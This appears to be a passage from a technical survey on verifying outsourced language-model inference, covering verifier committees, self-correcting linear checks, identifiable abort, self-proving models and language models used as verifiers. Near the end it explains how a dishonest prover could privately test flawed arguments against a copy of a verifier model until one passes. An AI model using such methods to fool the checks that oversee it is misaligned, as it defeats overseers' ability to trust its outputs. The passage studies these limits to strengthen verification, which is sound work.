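The design assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest, but a small committee can still have a dishonest majority. If 300 of 1,000 verifiers are malicious, a random committee of five has at least three malicious members about 16% of the time. A server can therefore appeal to a new committee. In this example, an honest server would win its appeal about 84% of the time and a cheating one about 16% of the time, so a suitable fee makes appeals worthwhile only for honest servers.

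A server has no reason to appeal when verifiers accept its false reply, so the design relies on rewards and penalties meant to make honest voting each verifier's best choice. These may not work on a verifier that would gain more from the false reply than it can lose.

### Correcting a server that is usually right

For some functions, a client can get correct answers from a single faulty server, provided that the faults are not malicious. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains the method, which Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed. It works for linear functions, for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). The client picks a random r, asks for f(x + r) and f(r) instead of f(x), and subtracts the second answer from the first.

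Take f(x) = 7x modulo 101, and suppose a program has a bug that affects only x = 20. Asking for f(20) repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. But with r = 50, the client asks for f(20 + 50) = f(70), which is 86, and f(50), which is 47. The difference is 39, the correct value of f(20). The method fails only if r is 0 or 20, because one of the two questions is then f(20) itself.

x + r and r are each uniformly random, though not independent. If the program is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, each answer is wrong with probability ε, so their difference is wrong with probability at most 2ε. The client can repeat this with new values of r and take the most common result. For ε = 1%, one try fails at most 2% of the time, and a majority of five tries fails at most about once in 13,000. For ε = 20%, one try may fail 40% of the time, and the majority of 101 tries can still be wrong about 2% of the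 time. Above 25%, the majority may be wrong however many times the client tries.

The client therefore has to test the program first. It checks on random inputs that the answers for x₁ and x₂ add up to the answer for x₁ + x₂. A program that computes 8x instead of 7x would pass this test, so the client also checks that raising the input by 1 raises the answer by 7.

All of this assumes that the program's errors are fixed before the client picks r. A server that adapts can answer every test correctly and start cheating afterward. If the client always asks for f(x + r) first, the server can add 1 to the first answer of each pair, and every try then gives f(x) + 1. If the client shuffles the two questions, each try gives f(x) + 1 or f(x) − 1 with equal probability, and never f(x). *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (1989), by the same three researchers,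 covers such programs.

*From Secrecy to Soundness*, by Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz, describes a client that corrects the errors of a buggy server and aborts when it detects a malicious one. Like the client of Chung, Kalai and Vadhan in the previous section, it mixes disguised tests with its real questions. But it requires only most of the tests to come out right, and it accepts the majority answer among the real results.

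Even if a server cannot tell the real input from the test input, in some encryption schemes it could alter all its replies in a way that changes the decrypted result only for the real input. Applebaum and colleagues prevent this by requiring every wrong reply to produce a wrong result, so the client can always detect cheating on a test input.

Because self-correction relies on linearity, it applies to a language model's matrix products but not to the nonlinear steps between them. *Maverick* uses the same subtraction in its masking, but only to hide the inputs.

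### Naming the cheating party

A protocol that has to stop can at least reveal who cheated. With ordinary security with abort, an attacker can cause one abort after another, as Chung, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multiparty Quantum Computation with Publicly Verifiable Identifiable Abort*. With identifiable abort, the honest parties agree on the identity of a cheating party whenever the protocol stops, so they can exclude it and start again. If two of five servers cheat, the protocol aborts at most twice, assuming it still works with the three honest servers that remain.

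A client with a single server already knows who failed it, but it may have to convince others to get a refund or enforce a penalty. Chung and colleagues give the example of a client who refuses to pay because a company provided no service, while the company insists that it did. They note that in non-quantum protocols, outsiders can identify the culprit if the parties broadcast their messages with proofs that the messages follow the protocol.

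For a model server, the evidence must include the server's signature on the request, the reply and the proof together. Without it, a client could damage a valid proof and blame the server, or present a proof that belongs to a different prompt. Outsiders must also be able to repeat the check, as they can with *Sable*. After a refereed dispute, the signed hashes around the disputed step and the data needed to recompute that step are enough. In *VeriLLM*, the scheduler that passes data between servers also signs each commitment, so outsiders can tell whether the scheduler or a server altered the data.

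A server's failure to reply is harder to prove, because it leaves no signed message. The client and server can post their messages on a public channel with a deadline, so everyone can see if one is missing. To keep the exchange private, the client would have to encrypt its prompt and the server its reply. Outsiders would then need a further proof that the encrypted messages contain what they should.

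Privacy also limits how many cheating parties a protocol can tolerate. Suppose n parties compute something together from their private inputs, and the protocol guarantees delivery when up to t of them cheat, where t is less than half of n. Chung and colleagues report that the protocol can offer security with abort against at most n − 1 − t cheating parties. With five parties, a protocol that guarantees delivery despite one cheating party can offer security with abort against at most three, and guaranteeing delivery despite two lowers that maximum to two. This limit does not apply to refereed delegation, because the client is assumed to be honest and lets the servers see its input.

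### Two servers that hide the prompt

The protocol of Gupta and colleagues also uses two servers, but to keep the prompt private. Either server may be malicious, and neither learns anything about the client's queries as long as the two don't collude. The model must have open weights, and its owner posts extra data with them that the client uses to verify the result.

Gupta and colleagues report that the protocol is about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, the encryption method that Pal and colleagues used with their sentinels. SIGMA does not verify results. The servers do no work beyond running the original model. The client stores 179 MB for Llama 2, compared with 140 GB for running the model locally.

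Merbaum and colleagues note that the verification has computational soundness and requires that the party preparing the extra data not collude with the server that performs the computation. *Maverick* does not need this trust, but it uses much more storage.

Gupta and colleagues guarantee privacy and verification, but not that the client will get an answer. If one server returns a false result, the client can detect it but should expect to abort, as it should if a server stops responding. The honest server can't take over, as it can in refereed delegation, because the client would have to show it the prompt for it to run the model alone. To get an answer without giving up privacy, the client has to find another pair of servers that it trusts not to collude.

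## A correctly executed model and a true answer

All the methods so far help the client get f(x), and for a language model f(x) is whatever text the model produces. Suppose a user asks an open model whether 8,051 is a prime number, and the model replies that it is. The server runs the model faithfully and attaches a valid proof from a system such as *Sable* or FlashProve, so the client accepts the reply. But 8,051 is 83 × 97, so the reply is false. The protocol still worked correctly, because the proof only shows that the committed model produced this text.

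Suppose a dishonest server passes the question to a cheaper model, and that model correctly replies that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Pal and colleagues want to detect this kind of substitution. The server can't prove that the advertised model wrote the reply, so the client aborts and discards a true answer. The same would happen if a provider employee corrected the advertised model's mistake by hand.

A proof of inference lets the client rely on the model's test results. The integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 92.2% on GSM8K, so a client that sends it similar math problems should expect about 78 wrong answers in every thousand, each with a valid proof. Without the proofs, the client couldn't rely on that error rate, because it wouldn't know which model had answered.

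### Checking the answer itself

For some problems the client can ignore how the server found the answer. If it asks for two factors of 8,051, both greater than 1, it can check the answer by multiplying the numbers it gets back. The server may use any model, or none. The client needs no commitment to the weights, no shared seed and no rules for rounding. Checking can also take far less computation than finding the answer. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in microseconds, but nobody has publicly factored a 600-digit product of two such primes.

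Other true claims have no known short evidence, but a server can still prove some of them interactively. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, give the example of two graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The server can prove that the graphs are the same apart from their labels by sending the relabeling that turns one into the other. To prove that they differ, it has to pass a test. The client secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the server which one it picked. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough server can always tell. If they don't, the shuffled graph could have come from either one, so the server can only guess and is right half the time. A false claim passes 23 rounds with probability 2^-23, or about one in eight million.

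This approach requires a mathematical definition of a correct answer. The server also has to produce evidence that its answer is correct, which can be harder than producing the answer, so a model may answer correctly and still fail the check.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to supply this evidence. They start with a verifier, an ordinary program written by people for one kind of problem, with a proven soundness error s. The model gives an answer y to a question x, and the verifier then questions the model and accepts or rejects y. A model is β-self-proving if

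Pr[the verifier accepts y] ≥ β,

where x comes from a fixed distribution of questions and y from the model. Amit and colleagues call this probability the model's verifiability.

Soundness depends only on the verifier, so it holds for every question, even against a prover that has read the verifier's code. Completeness is weaker than in a classical proof system. Some ideal prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer, but the trained model only imitates that prover, and its success rate is an average over the chosen questions. Since the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a β-self-proving model is correct on at least a fraction β − s of those questions.

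In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate recorded exchanges that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and the training program updates its weights only when the verifier accepts them. This method needs no recorded proofs, but it requires a model whose proofs the verifier already accepts some of the time.

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. As evidence, the model supplies two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that 1·212 − 1·159 = 53 and that 53 divides both inputs. Any number that divides 212 and 159 also divides 212 − 159, so no common divisor is larger than 53. An answer of 51 would fail because 51 doesn't divide 212. An answer of 1 would also fail, even though 1 divides both inputs, because every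 sum of whole-number multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. No wrong answer can pass both checks, so the soundness error is zero.

The model was a small GPT with 6.3 million parameters, and the inputs were numbers up to 10,000. The table shows the results for 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
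| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain transcript learning, the client would reject about 40% of the answers, although nearly all the answers are correct. Verifier feedback improved a weaker model that had proved fewer than half its answers, but the run took more than a month on one GPU. Adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training data worked better and took about 75 minutes per run. The resulting models also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than the training data included.

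Greatest common divisors are so easy to compute that the client has little reason to outsource them. The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, with a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy. The 96% applies only to pairs drawn the same way as the training data. On other inputs the model might fail far more often, but the verifier would still reject every wrong answer. Each kind of problem also needed its own model.

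### Proofs from general-purpose models

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is now a common way to train language models, and Amit and colleagues regard it as an implementation of their feedback method. Many of these rewards come from comparing the model's final answer with an answer key. That works in training, but a client with a new question has no key, so the model still has to supply evidence that the client can check.

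Shu and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models can do this without special training. They gave ten models the 100 tasks in their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, which cover 15 families of problems. In 36 tasks the model has to find a single piece of evidence, and in 40 it has to complete an exchange of several rounds, like the one with the two graphs. The other 24 require a proof in Lean or one of two other formal systems. Every verifier has a soundness error of at most 2^-23.

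GPT-5.6-Sol passed 62 tasks on average over three runs, including 21 of the 40 multi-round tasks. The smaller GPT-5.6-Terra passed about 41, including nine multi-round tasks. The claims to be proved were all true, so each failure is a failure of completeness. On eight of the multi-round tasks, Sol found the right method but failed for other reasons, such as mishandling the protocol. Hints about how each problem had been constructed raised Terra's score on these tasks from nine to 22.

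The pass rates show that one model can work with many different verifiers. But they don't predict how often a model could prove its answers to ordinary questions, because Shu and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one weaker model failed.

### Questions that depend on people or the web

Some questions, such as whether two medicines are safe together or whether a contract is well drafted, aren't mathematical. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations that consult an oracle, a source such as a human expert or the web that the verifier can query but can't analyze. It cites a proof that no efficient protocol with one prover works for all such computations. For example, if the result depends on every one of a million expert judgments, the verifier has to check all of them.

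Chen and colleagues construct protocols for computations that are robust, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. This robustness makes spot checks enough for the oracle's part. One of their motivating examples, a long legal contract, may not be robust, because a single bad clause can ruin a contract. And if the expert or the website is wrong, a sound proof will again accompany a false answer.

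### A language model as the verifier

A language model can question another model about almost any subject, even without a mathematical definition of a correct answer. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests this on multiple-choice questions. One model, the prover, picks an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. The other, the verifier, is often smaller. It accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. The prover then defends that claim and may change its answer. After 12 turns without a verdict, the attempt counts as rejected. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

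The first row of the table is for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The other rows are for Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set written by experts in many fields. "Accepted" means accepted without changes. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and acceptance rates.

| Prover and verifier | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
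|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 52.2% | 52% | 84% |
| Exam: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 33% | 23% |
| Exam: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 37.1% | 65% | 69% |
| Exam: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 39% | 67% |

On GPQA, accepted answers were right 32 percentage points more often than the others, and each question took only about three model calls. But the verifier accepted about half of the wrong answers. Asking Sonnet each question eight times and checking whether the answers agreed was simpler and better at picking out right answers. All eight agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right.

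On Humanity's Last Exam, the verifier in the same pair of models accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so a client would have done better to trust the answers it didn't accept. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognized and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. The gap in acceptance rates nearly vanished for the second pair and returned for the strongest, but 41% of the answers that the strongest pair accepted were still wrong.

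Calculating the gap requires knowing the right answers, although Sedoc and colleagues describe its collapse as a warning that works without them. A client with a new kind of question can't tell from the verdicts alone whether its verifier matches the first row of the table or the second.

### Why proven error bounds do not carry over

Freivalds' check modulo 101 misses a wrong matrix with probability at most 1/101, whatever the matrix is. The server can choose the matrix, but it cannot influence the client's random numbers or the arithmetic that follows. A language model's verdict, by contrast, depends on an argument that the prover writes.

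Suppose tests show that a verifier model accepts 10% of flawed arguments. If its errors were independent, checking each argument three times would reduce the error to 0.1%. But if the verifier accepts an argument because of its wording, it will probably accept the same argument every time, so the error stays near 10%. A dishonest server can also run its own copy of the verifier, test flawed arguments in private and send one that passes, which at this rate takes about ten tries. The verifier's soundness error is then close to 1, even though its average error is 10%. Sedoc and colleagues exclude such attacks by assuming that the prover honestly defends its best answer.

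*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), proves soundness for a person questioning a language model if each check has a known limit on how often it passes a false claim. The limit must hold whatever the model replies and whatever happened earlier in the conversation. For example, an organizer can test the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking one of its J requirements, chosen at random, against fixed records. If there is a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is.

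People also make mistakes when they check. Suppose a perfectly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and a person carries it out correctly with probability at least c. The person's check then passes a false claim with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). For example, suppose a person does five Freivalds checks with q = 1/2 and an assumed c of about 0.99. Under the assumed error rates, an incorrect matrix product passes all five with probability at most 3.3%, and a correct one passes with probability at least 91.1%. More checks would lower both bounds.

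Zhang and colleagues allow a language model to do the checking only if the same kind of limit holds for it. Nobody has proved such a limit for a general-purpose model, and these models have known weaknesses a prover could exploit, such as favoring answers for their length or position. In two further tests, Zhang and colleagues told the prover to defend wrong answers, and the verifier rejected most of them. This is encouraging, but the tests cover only the arguments those provers wrote.

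*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls a prover checkable if some verifier accepts all its correct answers and no adversarial argument can make that verifier accept a wrong one. Training can bring a neural verifier closer to meeting both conditions, but the second covers every possible argument, so no test set can show that it holds.

A proof of inference for the verifier model wouldn't establish that the argument is correct either. It would stop a server from inventing the verdict, because it would show the client that the committed verifier was run on the argument and accepted it, but the verifier could have accepted a wrong argument.
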